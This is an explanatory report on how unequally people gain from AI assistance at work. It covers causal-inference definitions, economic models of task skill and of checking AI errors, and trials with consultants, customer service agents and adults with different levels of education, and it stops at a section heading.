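# Who gains most from AI assistance, and can it be predicted in advance?

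## What it means to gain from AI and to predict the gain

AI assistance is help that a person gets from an artificial intelligence system while doing their own work. For example, a programmer might accept code that a model proposes, a customer service agent might send a reply that a model drafted, or a consultant might ask a chatbot to outline a report. Since chatbots built on large language models came into wide use in 2023, researchers have run many trials in which only some people or firms get such a tool. The average result is often a gain, but the gains are very unequal. In some trials the weakest performers gained most, in others the strongest did, and in a few some users did worse than they would have without the tool.

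Knowing who will gain from AI would help employers that have fewer licences than staff, and anyone who wants to know whether AI will widen or narrow differences in pay. To use the evidence, they first need to be clear about what counts as a gain and what it would take to predict one.

### The treatment effect

Statisticians define a person's gain from a tool by comparing two possible outcomes, the person's result with the tool, Y(1), and the same person's result without it, Y(0). The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If an analyst would need 10 hours to write a report alone and 6 hours with a chatbot, the effect is −4 hours, a saving of four hours.

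The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) treats everyone as having two outcomes in principle, one with AI and one without it, but we can only ever observe one of them. For example, an analyst writes a report either with a chatbot or without it. Having her write it twice does not help much, because by the second time she knows the material.

A randomised trial cannot show how much each person gains from a tool, but it can estimate the average effect. Chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups are alike on average beforehand, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over everyone. If people chose for themselves, keen or struggling people might use the tool more often, and the comparison would mix their other differences with the tool's effect. The same comparison among people who share a known characteristic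 W, such as less than a year in the job, estimates the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W]. This is still an average, so two novices with the same W may respond in opposite ways.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how little a trial reveals about single cases. It reanalyses a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced software developers worked through 246 tasks, some with early-2025 AI tools and some without. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The same data are consistent with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The trial shows the spread of times with AI and the spread without it, but not how long any one task would have taken both ways. A small loss on nearly every task would therefore fit the data as well as large gains on many tasks and larger losses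 on the rest.

Y(0), the outcome without the AI tool, also needs more care than it usually gets. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run trials of this kind. Several pointed out that people without the AI tool still use other tools, such as a search engine or an editor that completes lines of code, so every gain is relative to what those tools already provide. Y(1), the outcome with the AI tool, can also change during a trial, since the provider may update the model. And the definition assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else has the tool, which fails when workers pass on what they have learned from it to colleagues in the comparison group.

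### Access and use

Most trials hand out an offer, and people then do with it what they like. The effect of access is what the offer does, averaged over everyone who got it, including those who ignored it. The effect of use is what the tool does for the people whom the offer led to use it. Economists call the first intention-to-treat and the second the local average treatment effect. Here are four invented workers for whom, unlike real ones, both outcomes are known:

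| Worker | Prior skill | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saved by using it | Uses it if offered? | Saved by the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | low | 10 | 6 | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Ben | low | 8 | 6 | 2 | no | 0 |
| Carla | high | 5 | 4 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Dev | high | 4 | 5 | −1 | no | 0 |

If all four workers used the tool, they would save an average of 1.5 hours each. The conditional effect is 3 hours for low-skill workers and 0 for high-skill workers, one of whom gains while the other loses. Offering the tool saves only 1.25 hours per worker on average, because Ben and Dev don't use it. Half the workers take up the offer, so the effect of use is 1.25 ÷ 0.5 = 2.5 hours, the mean of Ana's 4 and Carla's 1. A researcher can calculate this without the table, because a trial measures both the 1.25 hours and the take-up rate. The calculation is valid only if the offer has no effect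 on people who ignore it and discourages nobody from using AI. The result is an average for Ana and Carla and doesn't show what Ben would have saved.

To estimate the gain from using AI in a randomised trial, researchers divide the difference in average results between the groups by the difference in their rates of AI use. In the trial reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 84% of the people given an assistant used it, and an estimated 13% of the comparison group used AI against instructions, so the divisor is 0.71 rather than 0.84.

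The estimated gain also depends on what counts as use. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Access cut the time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of nearly 12. Among workers who became regular users because they were given access, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, with regular use defined as use in at least half of the weeks. Over 90% tried the tool at least once, so counting any use would have given an estimate close to 1.3 hours. The larger estimate also assumes that occasional use saved no time. If it did save some, 3.6 is too high, because that time is counted as a gain to regular users.

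Whether a study measures the effect of access to AI or of using it can decide which group appears to gain more. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a four-week trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in early 2024. It covered 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job, whom the researchers sorted into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 6.4% in the bottom fifth and 3.9% in the top fifth. Going from no use to use in every chat cut that time by practically the same amount in both groups, 15.5% in the bottom fifth and 16.7% in the top. The bottom fifth gained more from access because they used the suggestions in 39% of their chats, against 18% for the top fifth.

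An employer can only offer workers the tool, so the effect of access is what matters when deciding who gets a licence. The effect of use is a better guide to what the tool does for a particular worker.

### Measures of gain

Suppose AI cuts a novice's time on a task from 10 hours to 7 and an expert's from 4 to 2.5. Who gained more?

| Measure | Novice | Expert | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per task | 3 | 1.5 | novice |
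| Share of time saved | 30% | 37.5% | expert |
| Tasks in a 40-hour week | 4 → 5.7 | 10 → 16 | expert |
| Rank, beside a colleague without AI who takes 8 hours | third → second | stays first | novice |
| Value of the hours saved, at $30 an hour for the novice and $50 for the expert | $90 | $75 | novice |
| The same, at $30 and $80 | $90 | $120 | expert |

Each of these rows is a valid way to measure the gain. The tool is equalising in hours, since the gap between the two people shrinks from 6 hours to 4.5, but disequalising in relative speed, since the expert goes from 2.5 times as fast as the novice to 2.8 times. Rank is a poor measure at the top because someone already in first place can't move up. The money value of the time saved depends on wages, and the expert's saving is worth more whenever the expert earns over twice as much per hour as the novice. This value also doesn't show who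 receives the money, since a freelancer who charges by the task keeps the gain but a salaried employee may just get more tasks.

With success rates, too, which group gains more depends on the measure. Suppose a strong group goes from 50% right to 75%, and a weak group from 20% to 43%. The strong group gains more percentage points, 25 against 23, but the weak group more than doubles its rate while the strong group's rises by half. The odds of success, right answers divided by wrong ones, triple in both. *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* (2025) reproduces an example of this kind from US Food and Drug Administration guidance on drug trials.

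Whether gains differ between people can depend on the units. In *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014) describe a training programme that adds the same number of dollars to everyone's earnings, and therefore a larger percentage to low earnings than to high ones. They also prove that when the treated group's outcomes are higher than the comparison group's at every percentile, the scale can be stretched so that the two distributions differ by a constant. This is a problem for essay grades and customer ratings, which have no natural unit. Such stretching cannot turn one person's loss into a gain, so a difference in the direction of the effect depends less on the choice of scale than a difference in its size.

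The same measure can give different results depending on how it is averaged. The slowdown in the METR data is 19% as an average of proportional changes and 24% in total hours, by Lijo's calculation. He also argues that measuring time means little without measuring errors, and proposes reporting the break-even point between the two. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix on average.

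At Alibaba, which agents gained most depended on the measure. Use of the assistant sped up problem identification most in the middle fifth of agents, by 37%. Customer ratings rose most in the bottom fifth and fell in the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem. The rating figures warrant caution because the estimated effect of access in the bottom fifth, 0.81 points on a five-point scale, is slightly more than the whole before-and-after rise among the agents there who had the assistant, from 2.18 to 2.98. If the estimate is right, none of that rise came from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad scores to recover by themselves.

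Users' own reports are another measure of gain, and their satisfaction doesn't always match the time they report saving. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only about 30 minutes a week, and over 100 who reported saving two hours or more were neutral or dissatisfied. Reported time savings can also be far off. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that the METR developers still believed after the work that AI had made them 20% faster.

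### Three questions about unequal gains

"Who gains most?" can mean whether gains differ from person to person at all, which groups gained more in a particular study, or whether a rule fixed beforehand would pick out the high gainers among new people. Answering one of these questions does not answer the next.

Researchers can sometimes show that gains differ without knowing whose are large. If a tool added the same amount to everyone's outcome, outcomes would be equally spread out in the two groups of a trial, so a difference in spread is a sign of unequal effects. Equal spread does not rule out unequal effects, because gains and losses can cancel out. Ding and colleagues used more refined tests of this sort to examine a large trial of Head Start, an American preschool programme. They found that its effect varied substantially even after allowing for children's age, second-language status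 and initial academic skill, so those three facts were not enough to tell which children gained more.

Finding which groups gained more in a study means comparing conditional effects, such as those for novices and experts. The result describes the people in that trial, and it can easily mislead. If someone compares twenty pairs of groups that do not really differ, about one pair should pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Selecting the best results also inflates their apparent size. Lijo simulated 200 tasks, each of which an AI got right 80% of the time, gave it ten tries at each, and labelled as reliable the tasks where at least nine tries succeeded. More than a third earned the label, with a measured success rate of 93%. On tries not used for labelling, their success rate was 80%, the same as for every other task. Picking out the people with the largest apparent gains and reporting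 those gains from the same data inflates the estimates in the same way.

A targeting rule ranks people by what is known about them before they get the tool. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, score such a rule by taking the average effect among the people it ranks highest and subtracting the average effect among everyone. With two licences for the four workers above, the rule "lowest prior skill first" gives them to Ana and Ben. The effect of access averages 2 hours for those two and 1.25 hours for all four, so the rule saves 0.75 hours more per licence than drawing lots would on average. A ranking unrelated to the gains scores zero. In two trials of blood pressure treatment, Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant sign that any of their rankings picked out the patients who benefited more,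 but in a large marketing trial they found clear evidence that some rankings picked out the people with larger effects.

Their calculation treats the rule as fixed and uses the sample only to test it. That is the standard for advance prediction. The rule must use only facts available before anyone gets the tool, its makers must settle it before they see the outcomes used to judge it, and the people in the test must have played no part in making it. The test should also assign the tool at random, since otherwise there is no sound estimate of the gain among people the rule ranks high. *Using Propensity Scores to Develop and Evaluate Treatment Rules with Observational Data* (2019) explains why the people in the test should be separate from those used to build the rule. If a rule is judged on the data used to build it, its benefit looks too large because the rule has partly fitted noise in those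 data.

The easiest way to meet the standard is split sampling, in which researchers build the rule on one part of a trial and test it on the rest. Testing the rule on a different trial is harder, but closer to what an employer does when applying a published rule. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) reports both kinds of test for widely used methods of predicting individual effects, using data from two large medical trials. The predictions failed both on held-back patients from the same trial and on patients from the other trial.

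AI tools change over time, and so do the people who use them. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete novice at using AI to gain little, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A rule that predicts a small gain for people inexperienced with AI could therefore be right when it is tested and wrong six months later, even for the same people.

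## What economic models say about who gains

A trial shows who gained from one tool at one time. To forecast who will gain from an untested tool, we need an explanation of why gains differ, and small mathematical models offer one. In two of these models, gains differ because workers differ in how good they are at each part of the job compared with the AI, and in how well they catch the AI's mistakes. An employer could measure both beforehand.

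### Skill at each task

Most jobs combine several tasks, and two people with the same job may be good at different ones. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, give each worker a skill L₁ at task 1 and L₂ at task 2, and define the worker's output as

Y = (½L₁^ρ + ½L₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≤ 1.

Economists call this a CES production function. The number ρ sets how well strength at one task makes up for weakness at the other. At ρ = 1, output is the average of the two skills, so an extra point of skill raises everyone's output by the same amount. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = √(L₁ × L₂), and an extra point at one task raises output more for a person who is good at the other.

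An AI with skill A at task 1 then becomes available. Workers know its skill and delegate the task if the AI is better at it than they are, so the larger of L₁ and A replaces L₁ in the formula.

Suppose output is the sum of the two skills, which is the ρ = 1 case without the one-half weights. P has skills (9, 3) and Q has skills (4, 6).

| AI's skill at task 1 | P's output | Q's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
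| 4 or less | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 2, P ahead |
| 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2, Q ahead |
| 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 3, Q ahead |
| 12 | 12 + 3 = 15 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 3, Q ahead |

Q delegates task 1 once the AI's skill passes 4, but P waits until it passes 9, so between those levels only Q benefits when the AI improves. A trial of an AI with skill 5 would find that Q, the weaker worker, gained and the gap halved, but this would not mean that better AI will keep narrowing the gap. At skill 8 the gap is as wide as it was at the start, but Q is now ahead, so a researcher who compared only the spread of outputs would see no change.

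If the AI did task 2 instead, with skill 6, P's output would rise to 15 and Q's would stay at 10. The workers are the same, but now the stronger one gains. We can therefore predict who will gain from workers' skill at the task the AI takes over, but not from their total output before the AI arrives.

Benzell and Myers derive their general results by comparing a high-output worker with a low-output one. If one worker is better at both tasks, so that skills are positively correlated, the gap first shrinks and then grows as the AI improves at one task. Here is an example with Y = √(L₁ × L₂):

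| AI's skill at task 1 | Strong worker (4, 9) | Weak worker (1, 2.25) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

When the AI has skill 4, only the weak worker uses it, and gains 1.5. When the AI has skill 16, both workers use it, and the strong worker gains 6 while the weak one gains 4.5, because good work on task 1 is worth more to someone who is also good at task 2. Raising the AI's skill therefore changes who gains most, even though the workers' own skills stay the same.

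If each worker is better at a different task, whether AI narrows the output gap depends on which task it does. Suppose the high-output worker has skills (B, 1) and the low-output worker has skills (1, C), with B > C > 1. An AI for task 1 closes the gap when its skill reaches (B^ρ + 1 − C^ρ)^(1/ρ), and after that the low-output worker produces more. An AI for task 2 widens the gap from the start. When AI can do both tasks, the shortest path to equal output is for it to improve evenly at both. The gap can disappear completely only because this version of the model has no task that people must do themselves.

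The later growth of the gap depends on measuring it as a difference in output. In the second table, the strong worker starts with four times the weak worker's output and ends with twice as much, so the ratio halves while the difference grows. The ratio never rises above its starting value when the strong worker is better by the same factor at both tasks, as Benzell and Myers assume in this case.

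A trial measures gains at a single level of AI capability. The gains at the next level depend on how the AI compares with each worker at each task, which can't be inferred from total output. Benzell and Myers therefore ask experimenters to measure workers' skills task by task, and the technology's capability relative to those skills. The 2026 version of their paper compares workers with the technology's "effective skill" and reports that, in many of the cases studied, inequality falls and then rises as the technology improves.

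Benzell and Myers also list ten earlier studies of automation tools. Seven, on jobs such as coding, legal work and customer support, found that the tool narrowed gaps between workers, while three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, found that it widened them. Benzell and Myers suggest that most studies found narrowing because people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others, and AI at the time was better than the weakest workers but not the best. Among 1,618 employed Americans, maths and verbal scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, had a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation was not negative in any industry or occupation. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the scores come from a national survey, not from the people in the trials.

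Workers' skills at two tasks may be correlated differently within a firm than in the population. If strong workers join firms with other strong workers, colleagues will have similar total output, and among people with the same output, whoever is better at one task must be worse at the other. Benzell and Myers prove that with perfect sorting of this kind, the correlation within a firm is always negative, even if it is positive in the population. Real sorting is looser, so the correlation need not be negative, but a trial inside one company and a trial with people recruited online could still find opposite results for the same tool.

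One way to test Benzell and Myers's model is to vary the AI's capability within a single trial, as Merali did with translators in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024). Merali first timed everyone on a task without AI. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the AI, task time fell by 21.1% among translators who had been slower than the median and by 4.9% among those who had been faster. This is what Benzell and Myers would expect while the AI is better than weak workers but not yet much better than strong ones. The AI models in that trial are now at least two years old, so the result doesn't show what happens once AI passes the strong workers too.

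### The ability to catch the AI's errors

Benzell and Myers assume that workers know when the AI will do better than they would. In practice, people often know only that a tool is usually right. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, ICML 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result.

The worker delegates the task with probability d and puts effort s into checking what comes back. Working by hand, they succeed with probability p_w, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. Checking catches an AI error with probability φ(s), for example 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's reliability as a checker. If they catch an error, they redo the task by hand. The overall chance of success is

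p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

The worker sets the reward for success against the loss from failure and the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work. The employer has its own rewards and losses, and Huang and colleagues call the value of the worker's choice to the employer "worker quality". They assume that

- the worker knows the AI's average success rate and chooses what is best for themselves;
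- each further bit of checking catches fewer new errors;
- better checkers end up catching at least as many errors, even after adjusting their effort;
- success matters more to the employer than to the worker, relative to the share of the worker's effort that the employer bears.

For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d, so the best choice is to delegate either nothing or everything. This produces the threshold result. Among workers who are poor at checking, those who are quick at the task do it by hand, and those who are slow delegate it without checking. Everyone who checks well enough delegates and checks. Quality rises only for workers whose checking reliability is above a boundary that depends on their speed. It stays the same for those who work by hand and falls for those who delegate but check too poorly.

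The parameters that Huang and colleagues use for illustration make the size of these effects clear. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, which bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. These four workers differ only in how costly the task is to do by hand and how reliably they check:

| Cost by hand | Checking reliability α | Worker's choice | Success rate without AI → with AI | Value to employer without AI → with AI |
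|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | delegates, doesn't check | 75% → 65% | 6.9 → 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.50 | delegates and checks | 75% → 76% | 6.9 → 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.34 | works by hand | 75% → 75% | 7.2 → 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.36 | delegates and checks | 75% → 74% | 7.2 → 7.0 |

The worker in the first row saves 2 in effort and gives up only 1.4 in expected reward, a tenth of 14, so it makes sense for them to delegate. The employer loses 2.6, a tenth of 26, and recovers little of it. The workers in the last two rows differ by only 0.02 in checking reliability, but the less reliable checker delegates nothing, while the more reliable one delegates everything and does slightly worse work. Differences in speed produce the largest jump. Of two poor checkers with α = 0.10, one for whom the task takes 1.5 in effort delegates it all and succeeds 65% of the time, while one for whom it takes 1.3 does it by hand and succeeds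 75% of the time.

A more accurate AI can lower a worker's value to their employer. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker for whom the task costs 1 stops working by hand and delegates without checking, and their value falls from 7.2 to 6.2. If the AI is still right only 65% of the time but the worker believes it is right 70% of the time, they make the same switch and their value falls to 4.9. If the AI is right 80% of the time, delegating without checking raises their value to 8.8. Poor checking therefore causes a loss only on tasks that the worker would do more accurately than the AI. As AI improves, there are fewer such tasks, but on those that remain its accuracy is closer to a human's and workers are more tempted to leave its work unchecked.

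Huang and colleagues apply the model to data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got all 14 findings right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would have done best to work without it. They present this as an illustration. It doesn't test the model, because they chose the parameters to fit the same data.

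A real test would measure people's checking ability before anyone got the tool, for instance by having them review AI outputs with planted errors. Researchers would then randomly assign access and use logs to track how much each person delegated and checked. The model implies that delegation jumps at some level of checking ability and that work gets worse among delegators who check poorly. The second prediction is the better test because Huang and colleagues show that the jump becomes a gradual rise if delegating more carries a small extra cost, so a gradual rise would not refute their account. Researchers could also raise the reward for correct work for randomly chosen participants, which should lead some who had delegated without checking to start checking.

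*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) looks at what happens when someone else checks the AI's output. In 2024/25, students at a UK university received podcasts and study guides for one half of a compulsory economics course. Google's NotebookLM generated the materials, and a named teaching assistant checked them. Dang and Nguyen calculated the difference between students' exam marks on that half and on the other half, then compared it with the same difference a year earlier. The materials were associated with a gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of it came from the bottom fifth of marks. That fits the idea that weak students benefit when they don't have to check the AI themselves. But no group received unchecked material, so the gain may have come from having more to study with. The average gain also weakened when Dang and Nguyen removed the lowest marks from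 the earlier year.

### Routine work and hidden errors

In routine work, where the AI is usually right and its mistakes are easy to see, weaker workers gain more at first in both models. Under Benzell and Myers's assumptions, the people who are worst at the task start using the AI first. In the model of Huang and colleagues, easy checking makes delegation safe, and people who are slow by hand save the most effort. The models' predictions differ after the AI overtakes everyone at the routine task. Benzell and Myers expect the remaining differences to depend on the rest of the job, so stronger workers may begin to gain more. Huang and colleagues expect slow workers to keep saving the most effort.

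Benzell and Myers's model does not treat hard-to-see errors as a separate case, because its workers never accept work worse than their own. In the other model, when errors are hard to see, good checkers gain, and poor checkers either avoid the AI or produce worse work. Dang and Nguyen argue that checking draws on knowledge of the subject, which weaker students lack. If that is also true at work, AI will widen the gap between stronger and weaker workers on such tasks. Weak checking may also explain why low-performing entrepreneurs in the Kenyan trial did worse with an AI adviser. However, Huang and colleagues treat checking and speed as separate abilities, so a slow worker who spots errors easily could gain a lot. For this kind of work, a test of checking would predict who gains better than past output would.

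Both models also assume that people never make good AI work worse, but there is evidence that people do. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 AI models or none. On analysis and writing tasks, graded from 0 to 7, people without AI averaged 3.52. The strongest AI models working alone averaged more than 6, but people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so many would have earned more by submitting the best models' answers unchanged. Under Benzell and Myers's rule, they would have done so. Huang and colleagues assume in their model that checking can only help, and they dropped from the X-ray data the few cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI.

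Each model also has its own omissions. Benzell and Myers leave out the time and effort that a tool saves, and they recognise that skill at using AI may also vary. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, for example, less educated participants gained more, but more educated participants used the assistant somewhat more effectively, which helps explain why the gap between them did not close. The main version of Huang and colleagues' model assumes that all workers are equally accurate by hand, so it describes differences in speed and checking but not in the quality of people's own work. Neither model covers wages or employment, which also depend on how employers respond.

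Both models treat a worker's abilities as fixed, but *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets them change. In its model, output depends on skill, effort and AI, and people build skill by making an effort. A better AI raises output at any given level of skill, but it also leads people to make less effort, which can lower their skill so much that average output falls. When people also differ in how well they handle unreliable AI output, those who start with an advantage may make more effort and build more skill, while others fall behind. These results come from mathematics rather than data. If they hold in practice, skill measured before a worker starts using AI predicts their gains less reliably the longer they use it.

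## Experiments in which everyone does the same task

In the models above, a person's gain depends on how well they do each task unaided and how well they catch the AI's mistakes. These abilities are hard to compare at work because people do different tasks. If a firm gives its hardest cases to its best staff, their results will understate their skill. Many researchers therefore set everyone the same task and give AI to only some of them.

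In a typical trial, everyone first does a short task without AI, which measures their baseline skill. The researchers then randomly choose who gets AI for the main task. Graders score the answers against written criteria without knowing who had help, so their opinion of AI cannot affect the scores. The researchers then compare the scores of people with and without AI, separately for those with low and high baseline skill.

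### The first trials

Noy and Zhang ran one of the earliest chatbot trials, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave 444 college-educated professionals office writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, access raised the quality of the writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time it took by about 0.83 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures spread; if about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60 on a test, it is about 10 points.) People who had done worse at baseline gained more.

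The best-known trial followed a few months later and is reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. About half of them had 90 minutes to develop an idea for a new shoe through 18 small assignments, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. One third worked without AI, one third had the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and one third had GPT-4 and a short course on how to prompt it. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the assignments and worked about 25% faster than those without AI, and graders rated their answers roughly 40% higher.

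Dell'Acqua and colleagues then split the consultants who had AI into halves by their score on the warm-up, which was about a new drink. The bottom half scored 43% higher on the main task than on the warm-up, and the top half 17% higher. Both figures compare AI users with their own earlier scores and leave out the consultants who had no AI. Some people land in the bottom half because they had a bad half-hour, and they would have improved anyway. The figures alone therefore don't show that AI helps weaker workers most, although people often cite them as evidence that it does.

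This regression to the mean could be large enough to produce both numbers. Suppose the halves averaged 4.0 and 4.9 on the warm-up purely through luck, both would have averaged 4.45 on the main task without AI, and AI adds 1.3 points for everyone. Both halves then reach 5.75, which is 44% above 4.0 and 17% above 4.9, although AI helped them equally. That is the extreme case, since the warm-up did predict later scores, though weakly. In the 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a consultant who scored one point higher on the warm-up scored only 0.17 points higher on the main task, averaged over people with and without AI. Even if the warm-up predicted nothing for the two-thirds who had AI, that average means a one-point difference on the warm-up predicted a difference of only about half a point for the third who didn't. So at least about half of the gap between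 the halves would probably have closed without AI. The journal version still reports that the bottom half gained most, but its text no longer gives the two percentages. It also has three graders for each answer instead of two, and puts the average gain in quality at 32%.

The other half of the consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers built this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but remarks in the interview notes pointed to a different answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the course. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong. These results fit the model of Huang and colleagues, in which hidden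 errors cause people who check too little to do worse with AI than without it.

A third early trial found the opposite of the consulting result. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, randomly gave students ChatGPT to prepare for one-to-one debates. The sample was 142 undergraduates in law, economics or business, who debated over three days, according to Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*. The trial's 2023 plan, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates*, was to give one group ChatGPT and a short training session and the other ordinary internet access, and to test whether the chatbot reduced inequality in debating skill. Instead, the chatbot increased inequality, with high-ability students gaining significantly more than low-ability ones. Roldán-Monés suggests that this happens when a task involves unpredictable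 exchanges and nobody can paste in the AI's answer. One trial of 142 students can't establish that explanation, because debating differs from writing a press release in many other ways.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reviewed such experiments and concluded that gains were especially large among less skilled and less experienced workers, but that results varied widely as tasks became more complex.

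### Adults with more and less education

The consultants were all highly skilled, and firms generally hire people who resemble each other, so a trial inside one firm cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between people with very different schooling. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, the source of the earlier figures on access and use, reports an experiment on this question with 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Between September and November 2025, they did a task that took about 20 minutes and earned up to $18 in gift cards. The 654 people in the more educated group had completed more than half of a university or college course. The other 520 had a high school diploma or had completed less than half of such a course.

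Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. A random half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, already loaded with the report. Content counted for two-thirds of the mark and writing for one-third. GPT-5-mini graded each answer ten times, and two students marked a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI. The researchers told the students not to mark down an answer for seeming too good. The students' marks correlated at over 0.9 with GPT-5-mini's.

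Afterwards, everyone had to state the root cause of the problem in their own words and answer two multiple-choice questions about the task, without the assistant. The table gives the average scores in standard deviations, with the average for the less educated group without AI set to zero.

| | No AI during the task | AI during the task | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task:** less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
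| **Task:** more educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap on the task | 0.55 | 0.14 | |
| **Unaided follow-up:** less educated | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| **Unaided follow-up:** more educated | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Gap on the follow-up | 0.30 | 0.20 | |

AI closed three-quarters of the performance gap between the more and less educated groups. The less educated group with AI did much better than the more educated group without it. The more educated group saved more time with AI, 1.5 minutes compared with 1.0, but that difference could be due to chance.

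This result is stronger evidence about who gains than the split of the consultants, because education is known before the trial, luck can't push it up or down like a score, and the researchers had registered their definition of the two groups in advance. Education would also have worked as a targeting rule. The average gain over everyone was about 1.01 standard deviations, and giving the assistant only to the less educated would have yielded about 0.23 more per licence than giving it out at random. On another task, education might be a worse guide. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, gave 1,041 British adults three short text tasks in July 2023 and encouraged half of them to use ChatGPT. AI improved the answers by 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations but did not narrow the gaps between education groups. The Argentine researchers point out that education made no difference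 to unaided scores in the British trial, so there was little gap to close.

In the follow-up, people who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, so the assistant had not stopped them from understanding the problem. Among less educated people, those who had used AI did slightly better. The gap between the education groups was somewhat smaller among people who had used AI, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The test came straight after the task and covered the same material, so it measured what people learned from this one problem. Measuring lasting skill would require a different kind of trial.

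How people worked with the assistant mattered more for the follow-up than for the task. The researchers grouped AI users by how many parts of the task they asked it to help with and by whether they spent more or less time than the median. Among people who asked for help with many parts, quick and slow workers scored almost the same on the task, 1.97 and 1.88. On the follow-up, the quick workers scored 0.07 and the slow workers 0.73. People weren't randomly assigned to work quickly or slowly, so part of the difference may come from other differences between the two groups.

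The chat logs help explain why the gap narrowed but may not have closed. The two groups used the assistant about equally, sending nearly three messages on average, asking for help with about 61% of the parts of the task, and telling it to draft the reply in about two-thirds of cases. The more educated were 7 percentage points more likely to start with a highly specific request and 7.5 points more likely to work through the conversation in a structured way. The less educated were 10 points more likely to paste in the AI's text whole, while the more educated more often reworded it or mixed it with their own writing. Among people who used the assistant, the measures of how they used it account for almost half of the variation in scores. These are correlations, and people who wrote better prompts may simply have understood the problem better to begin with.

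### Apprentices and harder work

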